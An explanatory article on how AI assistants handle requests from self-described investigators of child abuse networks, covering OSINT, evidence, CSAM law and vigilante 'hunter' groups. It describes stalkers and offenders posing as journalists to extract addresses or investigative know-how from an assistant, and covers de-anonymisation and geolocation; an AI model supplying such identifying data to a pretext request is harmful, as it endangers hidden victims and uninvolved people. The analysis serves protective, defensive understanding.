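# How AI assistants should help people who say they investigate abuse networks

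## The request, and the people who might be sending it

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude receive requests from people who say they are investigating an abuse network, a group of people who cooperate to exploit others. Reporters, academics, charities and private citizens do this work, and some of it protects children. Much of it also consists of finding out who people are, whom they know and where they live, which a stalker would want to know too. The assistant usually cannot check who is writing before it answers.

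### Abuse networks and open-source investigation

Some abuse networks trade child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images, video or other content that sexually depicts a child. Some traffic people, or pass children from one adult to another within a single town. Others coerce children online into sending pictures or hurting themselves. These kinds overlap. CommonProtect's *The challenges of developing a comprehensive response to organised child sexual abuse* (2022), part of a review of Commonwealth legal systems, describes abuse by several adults acting together as a common setting for making and distributing CSAM.

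The word "network" suggests more structure than many of these groups have. When the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse (IICSA), a British public inquiry, began to investigate them, it found no specific definition in law, guidance or practice, so it wrote its own in 2019. Under the definition in its *Child sexual exploitation by organised networks investigation report*, two people are enough, identified or not, if they are associated with each other and are known to take part in or facilitate the sexual exploitation of children. Introducing a child to someone else for that purpose counts, as does letting others use a property for it. The cases IICSA reviewed included men from the same place of business, registered sex offenders who associated with others, and outsiders who reached a child through a member of the child's family. IICSA also cites a December 2020 Home Office paper, which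 found no common structure among such groups and noted that many grow out of existing social ties.

This breadth makes an investigator's work harder. A landlord who never touches a child can belong to a network. But if networks grow through ordinary acquaintance, an offender's contacts will also include colleagues, cousins and neighbours who know nothing about the abuse, so any diagram of who knows whom will include innocent people.

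Outsiders mostly investigate such groups through open-source intelligence (OSINT), which uses only publicly available material, such as posts, photos, maps, company records and court files. Alexa Koenig, of the Human Rights Center at Berkeley's law school, counts publicly accessible information as open source if a person can get it by observing, asking or paying, but not if it comes from illegal means or legal process. This includes a company filing bought for a small fee but excludes emails from a hacked mailbox and phone records that police obtain with a warrant.

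The UN human rights office (OHCHR) describes open source investigations a little more loosely, as formal and systematic online inquiries into alleged wrongdoing that rely at least partly on public information. It says they matter most to investigators who cannot reach a crime scene in time. Its handbook, the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), covers human rights violations and international crimes, but a charity analyst tracing a chat group uses many of the same methods.

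Koenig's definition depends on how someone gets the information, not why they want it, and this is where the difficulty for an assistant starts. *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) points out that the same tools and methods can be used to expose someone's private life, or to stalk, harass or impersonate them. It also warns that the line between OSINT and unauthorised access blurs faster than people expect when the information is one more click away. A request for help with OSINT is therefore often dual-use, because the same answer can serve a protective purpose or a harmful one.

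### Who might be writing

A staff reporter wants a story that will withstand scrutiny in print and, if necessary, in court. The reporter normally has an editor, and often a lawyer who will ask how the paper knows its claims are true. A freelancer wants the same story but has much less support, and may have no commission yet and nobody to read a draft before it goes out. Freelancers thus tend to need an assistant's help more than staff reporters do, and they have less proof of their role.

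Academics usually look for patterns, such as how groups recruit or divide up tasks, and may not need real names. Charity analysts also look for patterns, so that they can warn parents or brief the police, but they sometimes have one particular child in mind. Content moderators need to know whether certain accounts are connected and whether an odd phrase is code. Many can already see account data that outsiders cannot, so they have less reason to ask an assistant for someone's home address.

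A survivor's aims are harder to predict. They may want to learn whether pictures are still circulating, whether the abuser was ever charged, or just what happened. A parent may have a chat log because it was on their child's phone. Survivors and relatives may also want a name and address, perhaps for the police or a civil claim, and perhaps for reasons they would rather not give.

Volunteers help in their spare time, for example by recognising an object or a view in the background of a picture and passing the tip to the authorities. Hunter groups are private citizens who pose as children online, or trace suspects, to confront, expose or report them. A hunter who plans a confrontation wants the suspect's name and home address. Some hunters would sincerely describe themselves as journalists.

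Other senders intend harm. A stalker may describe the target, often a former partner, as an abuser, which would explain both why the target is hiding and why finding them is urgent. An offender may want CSAM, a way to reach victims, or knowledge of how police and reporters catch groups like theirs. Malicious requests for that knowledge are the hardest to recognise, since a new charity analyst needs to learn the same things. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's published description of how its model should behave, gives a close parallel in which a question about the common tactics of people who prey on children could come from a malicious actor or a worried parent.

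These descriptions are of purposes, and one person can have several. For example, a survivor can join a hunter group, and a hunter can sell a story. It is also hard to classify people by their conduct, because honest investigators follow different professional practices. According to *Ethical considerations for open-source investigations into international crimes*, journalists are often not allowed to misrepresent who they are, while human rights researchers may use a false persona online to protect themselves and their investigation. So if a user mentions having joined a chat group under an invented name, that alone is little evidence of which kind of investigator they are, or whether they are one.

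### What the assistant can see

The model receives a list of messages, according to the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the company's counterpart to Anthropic's constitution. Each message is labelled with its source, which can be OpenAI, the developer of the application, the user, the model itself or a tool such as a web browser, and it can contain images as well as text. An assistant asked about an abuse network therefore has the user's words, any pictures the user attached, and the earlier turns of the conversation. Those earlier turns may be incomplete, because in a very long ChatGPT conversation the system shortens the history, favouring the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not realise which parts have gone.

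The assistant may also have instructions from an operator, the business or developer that builds a product on the model (OpenAI's word is "developer"). Operators typically give these instructions in a system prompt, a block of text that the model receives along with the conversation. As Askell and colleagues note, operators often do not follow the conversation as it happens. But if a newspaper builds a research tool for its own staff, the newspaper can say so in the system prompt, and that may be the only information about the sender that the sender did not write. A lone developer can be both operator and user, however, in which case the sender wrote that description too. In applications built on OpenAI's models, the assistant cannot know whether there is a separate end user, or what that person does with the answer.

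Some products add memory. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found several new pages about context and user history. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, this material includes earlier conversations, stored memories, files and the results of tools. A longer record can help an assistant distinguish someone who has spent months asking about court reporting from someone who asked last week how to find an ex-wife. But a stored note that the user is a journalist is usually just a record of the user's own statement, and it may be out of date.

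None of this proves that the user is a reporter. A user can upload a photo of a press card, but the assistant can't confirm that the card is real or belongs to the user. It also can't call the editor, or notice that the user knows nobody in the trade. If it has a search tool, it may find articles by a reporter with the right name, but it still won't know whether the user is that reporter. Motive is even harder to check, because even a real reporter could be trying to find a former partner.

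A claimed role is what a user says about their own job or purpose, such as "I am a journalist." It is normally an unverifiable claim, meaning that the assistant has no way to check it within the conversation and so can neither confirm that the user is a journalist nor establish that the user is lying.

### An invented request

Suppose that a user writes that they are a freelance reporter looking into an abuse network. They paste 40 messages from a chat group, none of them sexual, along with three usernames and a photo of the front of a house. They ask for four things:

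- (a) a map of who in the group has links to whom
- (b) advice on how to preserve the evidence
- (c) the place where the photo was taken
- (d) the real name and home address of the group's administrator

All four are ordinary things for an investigator to want, but they differ a good deal in how they affect other people. Part (a) rearranges material the user already has. Part (b) concerns the user's own files. Part (c) is geolocation, which means using what a photo shows to work out where someone took it. Part (d) is de-anonymisation, which means identifying the real person behind a pseudonymous account, and the user also wants that person's address. Publishing or sharing the address without consent would be doxxing.

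The assistant cannot verify that the user is a freelance reporter or that the chat group is an abuse network. It can read the 40 messages and judge whether they look like an abuse network's, but somebody selected them, and non-sexual messages between people who know each other may just as well come from a football club. The user has not said how they got the messages, which could be open source in Koenig's sense or come from a private group or someone else's phone. Nothing in the request indicates whose house it is. The user may think it is the administrator's, but it could be the home of a victim, or of a woman who moved away from the user.

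Several of the people described earlier could send this message word for word. The freelancer would want all four parts, though they might not need the address until they asked the administrator for comment. An academic might care only about (a). For a parent who found the messages on a child's phone, (b) could matter most, since evidence can disappear while the family decides what to do. A hunter would mainly want (d). A stalker has no interest in the map or the evidence and would include them only to make the rest look like journalism. A member of the group might read the answers to (a) and (b) to learn how much an outsider can reconstruct from 40 messages.

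### Two errors, and who pays for them

An assistant can mistakenly refuse to help an honest investigator, who then loses time and perhaps the story. A staff reporter can often ask a colleague instead, but freelancers and parents have fewer places to go. The greater harm is to anyone the network is still exploiting, who will never learn that an assistant declined to help. Official bodies do not reliably investigate these networks themselves. IICSA found that police forces in its six case study areas generally could not say how much exploitation by networks was going on. It also cites a Sky News report in which women alleged abuse by a group of men in Hull, while the local force reportedly said that it had no organised criminality of that kind.

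The other error is helping someone who means harm. This can endanger the person the answer exposes, such as a former partner who has moved away, a child whose home is in the photo, or a witness the group wants to silence. It can also damage an ongoing investigation if offenders learn what gives them away and change their habits. Giving an address to the wrong person is particularly bad because nobody can take it back once the user has read it.

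Whether an assistant wrongly helps or wrongly refuses, the people who stand to lose most are outside the conversation. Harm that follows from an answer may end in a police report that mentions the assistant, but an abandoned inquiry leaves almost no trace, so a company that counted only its complaints would probably underestimate the harm done by refusing. Weighing the two errors means comparing how likely and how severe each is, which takes both arithmetic and judgement.

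Users acting in good faith can still cause the second kind of harm. A genuine freelancer can misread a username and publish a stranger's address, and a sincere hunter can knock on the wrong door. The assistant can also make different mistakes on different parts of the request, such as refusing (b) to a parent or supplying (d) to a stalker. If both people send the same message and the assistant gives a single yes or no to all four parts, it either gives the stalker the address or leaves the parent without advice on preserving the evidence.

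## What investigators do, what help they need, and what the law forbids them

The hypothetical freelancer's four requests belong to different stages of an investigation. A map of contacts helps develop a lead, and advice on evidence helps protect what the user has already found. A location or a name may not be needed until someone has to check a claim or put it to the person accused.

Few researchers have asked people who investigate abuse networks what they want from AI, so much of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields. Cifliku and Heuer (*This could save us months of work*, 2025) interviewed eight investigative journalists from large German newspapers and news agencies for about an hour each, and showed them a video of a prototype that collects data from websites. Steffen and Mihaljević (*Ctrl-F-Resist*, 2026) interviewed 15 people at 12 German civil society groups, most of which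 monitor the far right online. These people's daily work is similar to that of a charity analyst watching chat groups. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (*Beyond the principle-practice gap*, 2026) interviewed 14 people involved with AI systems against human trafficking, including police officers, developers and civil society staff. All three studies used small samples recruited largely through contacts and referrals, so they show what kinds of need exist but not how common each is.

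### Finding a lead

A lead can be a tip, a username on a child's phone or an odd payment, and it is often buried in more material than anyone can read. The monitoring groups follow Telegram channels by hand, rerun the same searches, and play long recordings from start to finish because they cannot search them by keyword. Better search was the technical need they raised most often, and almost all of them saw value in automatic transcription. They were much less keen on software that classifies posts, partly because they feared its mistakes would damage their credibility. One of Cifliku and Heuer's journalists had about 18 websites to check regularly. Another thought that an assistant that could follow up first hints could save months.

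Even finding the right tool takes time. GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, describes a 2023 survey by the investigative collective Bellingcat in which only 15% of 153 participants said finding the right tool was easy. *OSINT Research Studios* (2024) adds that many investigators lack the programming skills that some tools demand. This is much less of a problem now that an assistant can write the program. All eight German journalists already used generative AI to do so.

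The files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who died in prison while facing federal sex-trafficking charges, show how much investigators may have to read. On 30 January 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had published 3.5 million pages. At a page a minute, one person would need more than 58,000 hours to read them. A hundred reporters doing nothing else would need about 15 weeks of eight-hour days.

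*Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that The New York Times built to help reporters search the released Epstein files. The newspaper counted roughly three million PDF pages, 1.1 million emails, about 200,000 pictures and over 1,000 sound and video recordings in the release. A reporter typed a question in plain English, and a language model turned it into database queries that searched the released files, the Times's archive and a feed of other outlets' headlines about Epstein. The model then wrote a report with citations, including a section on what the press had already covered, so that the reporter could see what was new.

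Repeated pages were a difficulty, because the department had released some documents several times. For each pair of pages, the team's method compares the text and the visual appearance and combines the two scores:

s = (text similarity + visual similarity + 1) / 3

It flags a pair as duplicates if s is at least 0.92, so the two similarities must add up to at least 1.76 out of a possible 2. After checking 400 pairs by hand, the team estimated that this rule caught 86% of true duplicates, but that only 28% of the pairs it flagged were duplicates. It had flagged about 630,000 pages, so some 450,000 were mislabeled. The paper's sample query excludes flagged pages, so a reporter who relied on a single search like this could miss a new page.

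Between February and mid-June, more than 100 journalists asked the agent 4,500 questions, seeking profiles of named people, unreported transactions, timelines of contact and coded language. Of roughly 60 targeted reports, at least 20 contributed to published articles, including one on the departure of Goldman Sachs's top lawyer. Most leads failed the paper's checks. The Times had told its reporters to treat the agent as fallible, distrust any statistics it gave, verify every finding against the documents and add their own reporting. Nguyen and colleagues built the system they are assessing and did not compare reporters who used it with reporters who didn't, so it is unclear how many of the stories would have appeared anyway. But it is hard to see how else a newsroom could have searched three million pages within days of their release.

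A freelancer has no engineering team, but smaller set-ups exist. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert, 2025) tested small language models on ordinary newsroom hardware with two document collections. The models could cite their sources accurately, but their reliability varied enough that a person still had to check their output. Their main advantage for this kind of work is that confidential files never have to leave the building.

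### Preserving evidence

Online material disappears, sometimes because its owner has noticed an outsider, so investigators copy it early. The German monitoring groups mostly use screenshots, downloads and written notes. Only one of the 15 practitioners worried that someone might later accuse them of tampering. That person's group has an independent web archive save the page and computes a cryptographic hash of its material, a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one pixel of a screenshot changes the hash, so a matching hash can show that the file is the same as when the hash was recorded. The archive's copy is better evidence that the screenshot was genuine in the first place, which a hash can't show.

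An assistant can explain all this, write a script that hashes a folder, and set up a log of where each item came from, who captured it and when. One journalist told Cifliku and Heuer that he wanted a "time machine" that would record his steps and take him back to the source of a fact. The freelancer with 40 pasted messages needs something similar. Pasted text may lack timestamps and account details, and it does not show any messages sent between the ones pasted. The assistant should say so and tell the user to keep the originals.

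In Europe, keeping evidence also creates legal problems. The monitoring groups need their records in case someone sues them over a public statement, but the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, limits what they may store about people. One participant said they work like journalists but are not journalists. Some groups have scaled back or stopped monitoring because of this. An assistant can help such a group write down what it keeps, why, for how long and who can open it, though a lawyer should check the result.

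The advice to copy early has one firm exception. An investigator must not copy sexual images of children, even as evidence.

### Linking accounts and following money

An investigator looks for repeated contact between accounts to find out whether they form a network. Given 40 messages, an assistant can map the links in seconds. A careful map shows the message behind each link and the kind of contact involved, because a reply to a joke and an offer to trade files are very different evidence. It also allows for people who appear in the chat but have done nothing wrong.

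Practitioners disagree about how readily to link an account to a person, which is a bigger step than linking accounts to one another. One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's participants, who works with dark-web intelligence, would use the data regardless of repercussions, holding that there is no right to privacy where people are being exploited. Another, who built tools for police and border settings, saw the benefit of linking personal data but thought that identifying individuals put a system in "a completely different category" of risk. This participant accepted that investigators would be able to do less as a result. The first view seems to assume that investigators already know who the exploiters are. Usually they link the data to find that out, and when they get it wrong, someone uninvolved in the crime loses their privacy.

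Payments can link people who never write to each other in public. The UK government's factsheet on a new law, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says that police increasingly see offenders running abuse sites for profit, for example by charging for access to restricted areas. Investigators trace payments through company registers, court exhibits and leaked accounts. An assistant can put the names, dates and sums into one table and point out recurring payments. It should calculate totals with code that the user can rerun, since a language model's own totals can be wrong. A transfer shows only that money moved between two people, so investigators need another source to establish what it paid for.

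### Corroborating and asking for comment

After the release of the Epstein files, pictures spread online that appeared to show Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, as a child with his mother, the film director Mira Nair, and Epstein. EBU Spotlight's *Dispatch*, a newsletter for broadcasters, summarises how VRT NWS, BBC Verify and France 24 debunked them. A watermark led to a self-described parody account on X. Google's detection tool showed that Google's AI models had generated the images. A search of the files found Nair's name once, in a 2009 email about a party after a film. Each check could have failed without affecting the others, so together they are convincing.

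AI can also fabricate the evidence an investigator hopes to find. An image model that "removes" a black box from a photo fills the space with a guess. CP24 reported that Bellingcat counted 27 fake images from 31 such requests to the chatbot Grok.

Text can mislead as well. Do-Ngoc and Carmel cite research showing that features investigators treat as signs of trafficking in escort advertisements also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. Proposed signs of labour trafficking also appear in ordinary job advertisements for migrants. If the user asks an assistant to argue the other side, it can list every factual claim in a draft beside the document that supports it, point out when two apparent sources both repeat a third, and suggest innocent explanations for a suspicious phrase. Three of the eight German journalists warned about hallucinations, which are plausible statements that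 a model has made up, so the user still has to check the documents.

Before publishing, a reporter normally puts the allegations to the people they concern. An assistant can draft that letter, with specific claims, a reasonable deadline and nothing that would identify a victim or a source. It can also warn that the letter may prompt a suspect to delete evidence or threaten a child, so if a child may be in danger now, the reporter should tell the police first. The freelancer usually doesn't need the administrator's home address to ask for comment, because a message to the administrator's account will reach the same person.

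### Publishing without exposing victims

Leaving out a victim's name is often not enough to hide their identity. A town, a school year and a parent's job may identify a child to everyone who lives nearby, particularly if another outlet has published different details. The harm can continue for years. According to the UK government, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images online, came across a web page linking to AI models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

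An assistant can read a draft and mark details that together identify someone, but sharing the draft with it is itself a disclosure. One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's participants warned that asking ChatGPT about a survivor could give away the survivor's data, and had seen organisations email each other unprotected spreadsheets because they didn't know better. The user can replace names and places with neutral labels before pasting anything, or use a model that runs on their own machine.

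Two of the teams in the same study decided it was safest to collect less information. One runs a chatbot for people who may be in an exploitative situation, and designed it on the assumption that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot has no accounts, collects no IP addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a button for leaving quickly. The other team considered adding photographs to a screening tool to tell apart workers with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the team rejected it because of the risk to the workers. An assistant can similarly ask a reporter whether a story needs a particular detail, such as a survivor's age.

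### What the material does to people who view it

People who work with records of other people's suffering can develop secondary traumatic stress. As *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material* explains, its symptoms are almost identical to those of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but the sufferer has only learned the details of the event and did not live through it. The symptoms include intrusive thoughts, emotional numbness and constant alertness.

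Most of the research concerns the police. *Wellbeing Among Police Personnel Investigating Online Child Sexual Abuse* (Lundmark, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 studies published between 2008 and 2024. Most officers and staff were not clinically impaired, but roughly 20 to 30% had high or severe symptoms, depending on the sample. In one set of Australian interviews, 30 of 32 investigators said the work had done them no substantial harm. These figures may slightly understate the harm, because most of the studies surveyed people only once and would have missed anyone who had already left.

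*Protecting the Protectors* (Conway, Redmond and colleagues, 2024), the largest British study of police who deal with CSAM, surveyed 661 officers and staff. It found substantially raised rates of depression and anxiety, but not of PTSD. Viewing the material and meeting victims were associated with worse mental health, but much less strongly than feeling successful and supported, or feeling betrayed by the institution, was associated with mental health. The survey can't establish which came first, since a depressed officer may also feel less supported. Still, the results suggest that a tool that only reduces viewing will leave much of the problem in place.

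Investigators outside the police may have less support. A freelancer or volunteer has no supervisor to notice that something is wrong, and *Practices and Policies Around Wellness* found large gaps in support even among the US police task forces on internet crimes against children. In *Mental Health Functioning in the Human Rights Field*, an online survey of 346 current and former human rights workers, 19.4% met the criteria for PTSD. The true rate could be lower, because people with symptoms may have been more willing to take part.

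Police investigators have asked for tools that spare them some of the distressing material, according to *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (2025). An assistant can help with text by summarising a long chat log and pointing to the few passages that somebody has to read. It can also suggest that the user stop for the day or split the reading with a colleague. It cannot review abuse images for the user, because the law forbids the user to have them or send them to anyone.

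### What the law says about abuse images

Lawrence Matthews had been a broadcast journalist for more than 25 years when the FBI searched his home in December 1996. One of his documentaries had won a Peabody Award, and in 1995 he had made a radio series about child sexual abuse images on the internet. While researching the series, he told the FBI about a woman who had offered him her two children for prostitution. He then went freelance and, by his own account, kept working on the subject. The FBI documented about 160 images that he had sent or received. Matthews said the people trading them would not talk to him unless he sent some too.

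The trial judge refused to let Matthews tell a jury that he had been doing research. He pleaded guilty to one count of receiving CSAM and one of sending it, kept his right to appeal, and lost the appeal. In *United States v. Matthews* (2000), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit accepted his version of the facts for the sake of argument and held that it made no difference. The court reasoned that the law on adult pornography mainly protects unwilling viewers, and a work's serious value can outweigh the offence it gives them, whereas the law on CSAM protects the child, who is harmed further by each new exchange, whatever its purpose. The statute requires a person to act knowingly but does not require a bad motive.

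Matthews received an 18-month sentence, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The trial judge would have considered a shorter one if Matthews had shown that research was his only purpose, but the FBI had found no notes for an article. In October 2000 the Supreme Court declined to review the conviction, as The News Media & The Law (2000) reported. The Fourth Circuit's ruling binds federal courts in only five states, and a district court in New York had earlier allowed a psychiatrist to argue that he possessed such images for research. But the Fourth Circuit disagreed with that decision, and no reporter could sensibly rely on it.

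This makes one part of the problem much simpler for an AI assistant. Matthews really was a journalist, but even a perfect check confirming his role would not have made any of his exchanges lawful.

The judges did mention a narrow defence, enacted by Congress in 1998, for people charged with possession who had fewer than three items and either destroyed them or reported the matter to law enforcement. It does not apply to charges of sending or receiving, and it would not protect a researcher who builds up a collection to study.

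The law in England and Wales is slightly less strict. Under the Criminal Justice Act 1988, a person charged with possessing an indecent photograph of a child can avoid conviction by proving that they had a legitimate reason for having it, that they had not seen it and had no cause to suspect what it was, or that they received it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The Act does not specify that journalism or research is a legitimate reason, so a reporter who was charged would have to persuade a court that it was.

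British law has recently made a separate allowance for testing AI. Testing whether an image model can produce CSAM means trying to make it do so, and a successful test creates an illegal image. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025) says developers therefore could not test for this, and that the change would let "authorised testers" from the technology industry and child protection charities do so. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, makes it a crime to possess or supply an AI model adapted to produce such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. It also lets the Secretary of State permit particular organisations to hold such models for purposes like testing. The testing defence therefore doesn't protect journalists unless the minister extends it to them. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's note from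 July, adds that only certain provisions of the Act had come into force by then.

The government's factsheet also supports part of what Matthews said. Some closed forums require newly made abuse images for entry, and people may abuse children specifically to produce them. An investigator who plans to get into such a group by trading images would break the law and add to the demand. An assistant should refuse to help with that plan, however convincing the investigator's story is.

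### What to do on finding such material

Investigators can come across abuse images at any stage, for example in a leaked folder or a chat group they had joined for another reason. They should stop looking and should not download, screenshot or forward the images, even to an editor, a colleague or an AI assistant, because doing so makes another copy. They can write down where and when they saw the images, with the web address or account name, and then report them. If a child seems to be in immediate danger, they should call the emergency services.

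Investigators can also report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the police or a hotline. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) takes reports from the public, and CARE describes it as one of the few organisations licensed to search for this material. In 2025 the IWF confirmed that 311,610 reports contained or linked to CSAM. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs the CyberTipline, and federal law requires online service providers to report apparent CSAM there once they know of it. Federal law places no such general duty on journalists, although state laws require some professions to report suspected child abuse. If a file is already on an investigator's own device, they should ask a lawyer or the police what to do with it, because deleting it may destroy evidence and keeping it may be a crime.

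Other material is harder to hand over, because a reporter may have promised a source confidentiality or a survivor may not want the police involved. One researcher in Do-Ngoc and Carmel's study, who works at an international organisation that assists victims, keeps the organisation's records separate from investigations and does not share them with law enforcement. An assistant can help the user work out which facts the police need to act and which would only reveal who talked.

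An assistant can also help people write reports. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) describes a multilingual tool that helps survivors of image-based sexual abuse fill in the formal reports that platforms and police ask for, which many people get stuck on. Experts consulted by the researchers found the approach promising, though it was only a pilot. A parent reporting a chat log on a child's phone faces much the same task. An assistant can turn the parent's account into a dated summary and tell them where to send it, without seeing any of the pictures.

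## Volunteers and vigilantes, and what becomes of their cases

Hunter groups usually give their evidence to the police, but many broadcast it first. Much of the argument over whether these groups protect children is about the broadcasts.

### How the groups work

The American television show *To Catch a Predator* made the method famous. In a typical sting, a group member called the decoy poses as a child and waits for adults to start a conversation. If one of them makes it sexual despite being told the "child's" age, the group saves the messages and confronts him at the agreed meeting place or at his home. More than 150 British teams carried out 1,148 of these confrontations in 2021, according to *What I learned from paedophile hunters* (de Rond, 2022).

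On the television show *To Catch a Predator*, the police arrived to make an arrest after the encounter. Today the encounter is more likely to end in shouted abuse and perhaps a scuffle, filmed on a phone and sometimes streamed live, according to Sottile's *‘To Catch a Predator’ spawned a generation of online pedophile hunters* (2026). The show went off the air in 2008 after one of its targets killed himself, but its imitators multiplied. Anchorage Daily News' *How vigilante predator catchers are infiltrating the criminal justice system* (2022) cites a Washington Post analysis that found at least 160 American groups in three years. Dozens are still active, according to The Daily Chronicle's *As ‘child predator hunters’ go viral, states grapple with the risks* (2026).

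Mark de Rond, an ethnographer at Cambridge, spent three years with one British team. He and two colleagues analysed the team's private chats and 831 pages of field notes for *To catch a predator*. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's summary of the study, *Catching paedophiles* (2022), members wanted to save children, but also saw their targets as evil and themselves as heroes, and liked having an audience. Many seemed to be survivors of abuse. The researchers argue that whatever first drew people in, the team's shared outlook soon shaped how they saw the work.

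Hunters also question each other's motives. The team de Rond studied spent nearly as much time judging other groups' stings as baiting suspects, and accused some rivals of hunting for entertainment. Yet almost all teams cared about viewing figures. One hunter was pleased that two stings in one weekend had drawn 250,000 and 200,000 viewers.

### The hunters' case

The groups mainly argue that the police are not doing enough. "If we can catch them why can't they catch them?" one hunter asked in BBC's *Police concerns over rise of 'paedophile hunters'*. A former child-exploitation investigator, writing for Police1, considers stings legally and operationally risky but blames poor funding and priorities. The investigator thinks the police should ask why the public is resorting to stings. Sometimes the suspect is a police officer. The first person caught by the founder of one Massachusetts group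 was a town's police chief, according to Mahoning Matters' *‘Predator’-catching group exposed town’s police chief. Are citizen-led stings helpful?*.

Another argument is that decoys keep offenders busy. The founder of an Indiana group told WTHR that every minute a predator spends talking to his team is a minute not spent talking to a real child. In Axios' *Number of child predator cases stuns investigators* (2026), a Colorado district attorney makes a similar point about official decoys, saying that suspects looking for children find detectives instead. The effect is probably smaller than these claims suggest, since a man can message a decoy and a child on the same evening. But an arrest could still protect children he would have approached later.

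Neither argument requires a livestream. Hunters justify livestreaming by pointing out that suspects are usually released on bail, and say that parents deserve to know who is living nearby. The worry is reasonable, but a livestream is a poor way to address it because most viewers live nowhere near the suspect, and if the group has made a mistake, it has warned everyone about an innocent man. De Rond notes that teams could hand their evidence to the police, hide the suspect's face, or wait for a conviction before uploading anything. He concludes that they know about these alternatives but keep livestreaming because the live confrontation is the purpose of the hunt; some teams care little about whether a conviction follows.

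### How many prosecutions use their evidence

Hunters' evidence does lead to prosecutions. Police in England and Wales used it in charging at least 150 suspects in 2017, according to Shine (2018), *Use of ‘paedophile hunter’ evidence increases seven-fold in three years*. Only 29 forces supplied figures, so the real total may have been higher. HuffPost UK notes that the evidence contributed to the decisions to charge but was not necessarily the only reason for them.

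The BBC later asked 45 police forces about a single offence, attempting to meet a child after sexual grooming, and 42 gave at least some of the figures. The Week's *Paedophile hunters and vigilante justice* reports that 252 of the 403 prosecutions for this offence in 2018, or 63%, involved hunters' evidence. It also gives a figure of 179 for 2018 when describing the trend since 2016, and doesn't explain the difference.

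Cambridge Judge Business School states that hunters helped to convict 60% of all child predators brought to justice in 2018. If that claim comes from the BBC's figures, it is badly wrong, because they cover only the offence of attempting to meet a child. Stings are particularly likely to produce that charge, since a man who sets out to meet a decoy has no real child to meet. Abuse within families and trade in abuse images would hardly show up in the figures. Decoys also catch men one at a time and may reveal little about whom they know, so even a successful sting may contribute nothing to an investigation of a network.

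Sky News reported in February 2026 that British police now arrest about 1,000 suspects a month for online child sexual abuse, close to the number of people hunters confronted in all of 2021. In one week in January, police safeguarded 407 children. There is no comparable figure for hunters, whose decoy conversations involve no real child, though some of the men they catch are surely dangerous to children.

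More recent figures on hunters' cases are patchy. To answer a 2025 request, Dorset Police had to search its crime records for several spellings of "paedophile hunter", and it holds no data on convictions. North Yorkshire Police declined a similar request under the cost limit in freedom of information law. Some cases still end in conviction. A man who tried to marry a decoy posing as a 13-year-old received three years and 10 months in prison, according to IBTimes UK's *Indian Man Who Tried To Marry 13-Year-Old Decoy Set up by Vigilantes* (2026).

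In the United States, the outcome of a sting seems to depend heavily on the local prosecutor. One Indiana group told NewsNation that its stings had led to 150 arrests and 61 convictions, but many jurisdictions refuse such cases because they expect them to fail in court. *Caught on camera, but not charged* (Goulding and Divin, 2026) reports that police and prosecutors in the Houston area say civilian evidence often falls short of the legal standard. Pennsylvania's association of district attorneys discourages stings, yet The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attorney asks the Pennsylvania Supreme Court to weigh in* (2024) found many of the state's prosecutors eager to charge the people caught in them.

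### What the courts accept

The leading British ruling is the UK Supreme Court's *Sutherland v Her Majesty's Advocate* (2020). Mark Sutherland believed he was messaging a child, but the recipient was an adult member of a hunter group. He sent sexual messages and images and arranged to meet at Partick station in Glasgow. Group members confronted him there, broadcast the encounter on social media and gave their evidence to the police. After his conviction, Sutherland argued that using this evidence violated his right to respect for his private life and correspondence under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

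The Supreme Court unanimously rejected his appeal. It held that he could not reasonably expect the recipient to keep such messages private, and that Article 8 did not protect this kind of communication with a supposed child. The court gave children's interests priority over any interest he had in being allowed to commit the crime, according to Police Professional's *Paedophile hunter groups do not violate human rights, Supreme Court rules* (2020).

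UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court rules there is no right to privacy against “paedophile hunters”* (2020) explains that the Human Rights Act binds prosecutors because they are public authorities, whereas the hunters were acting without police authorisation. The court therefore decided only whether prosecutors could use the messages, which is a narrower ruling than some headlines suggest. It did not decide whether the group should have shown Sutherland's face to the public, and the prosecution did not need the broadcast.

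Defendants also complain of entrapment, which roughly means that someone induced them to commit a crime they would not otherwise have committed. In The Economist's *Paedophile-hunters give the police a headache—and evidence*, a member of the British group Dark Justice replied, "These people trap themselves." Careful groups prepare for this argument. When a suspect told de Rond's team that he had thought the girl was 18, the team had a log showing she had told him three times that she was 12. The Colorado police unit also lets adults start the conversation, but a supervisor reviews the messages to make sure suspects know the supposed child's age and that nobody is entrapping them. A hunter group can adopt the same rules but has nobody independent to enforce them.

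### Harm to suspects and other people

The police accuse hunters of acting on weak evidence, disrupting investigations and exposing suspects and their families to reprisals. Simon Bailey, then the national police lead for child protection, said in Shine's article that hunters were "taking risks they don't understand". In Missouri, according to Police1, police arrested the leader of a group called Predator Poachers after its sting interfered with a police operation. Without access to police files, a group cannot know whether officers are already watching its target. Confronting him can give him time to delete messages or warn others, which is especially damaging if he belongs to a network.

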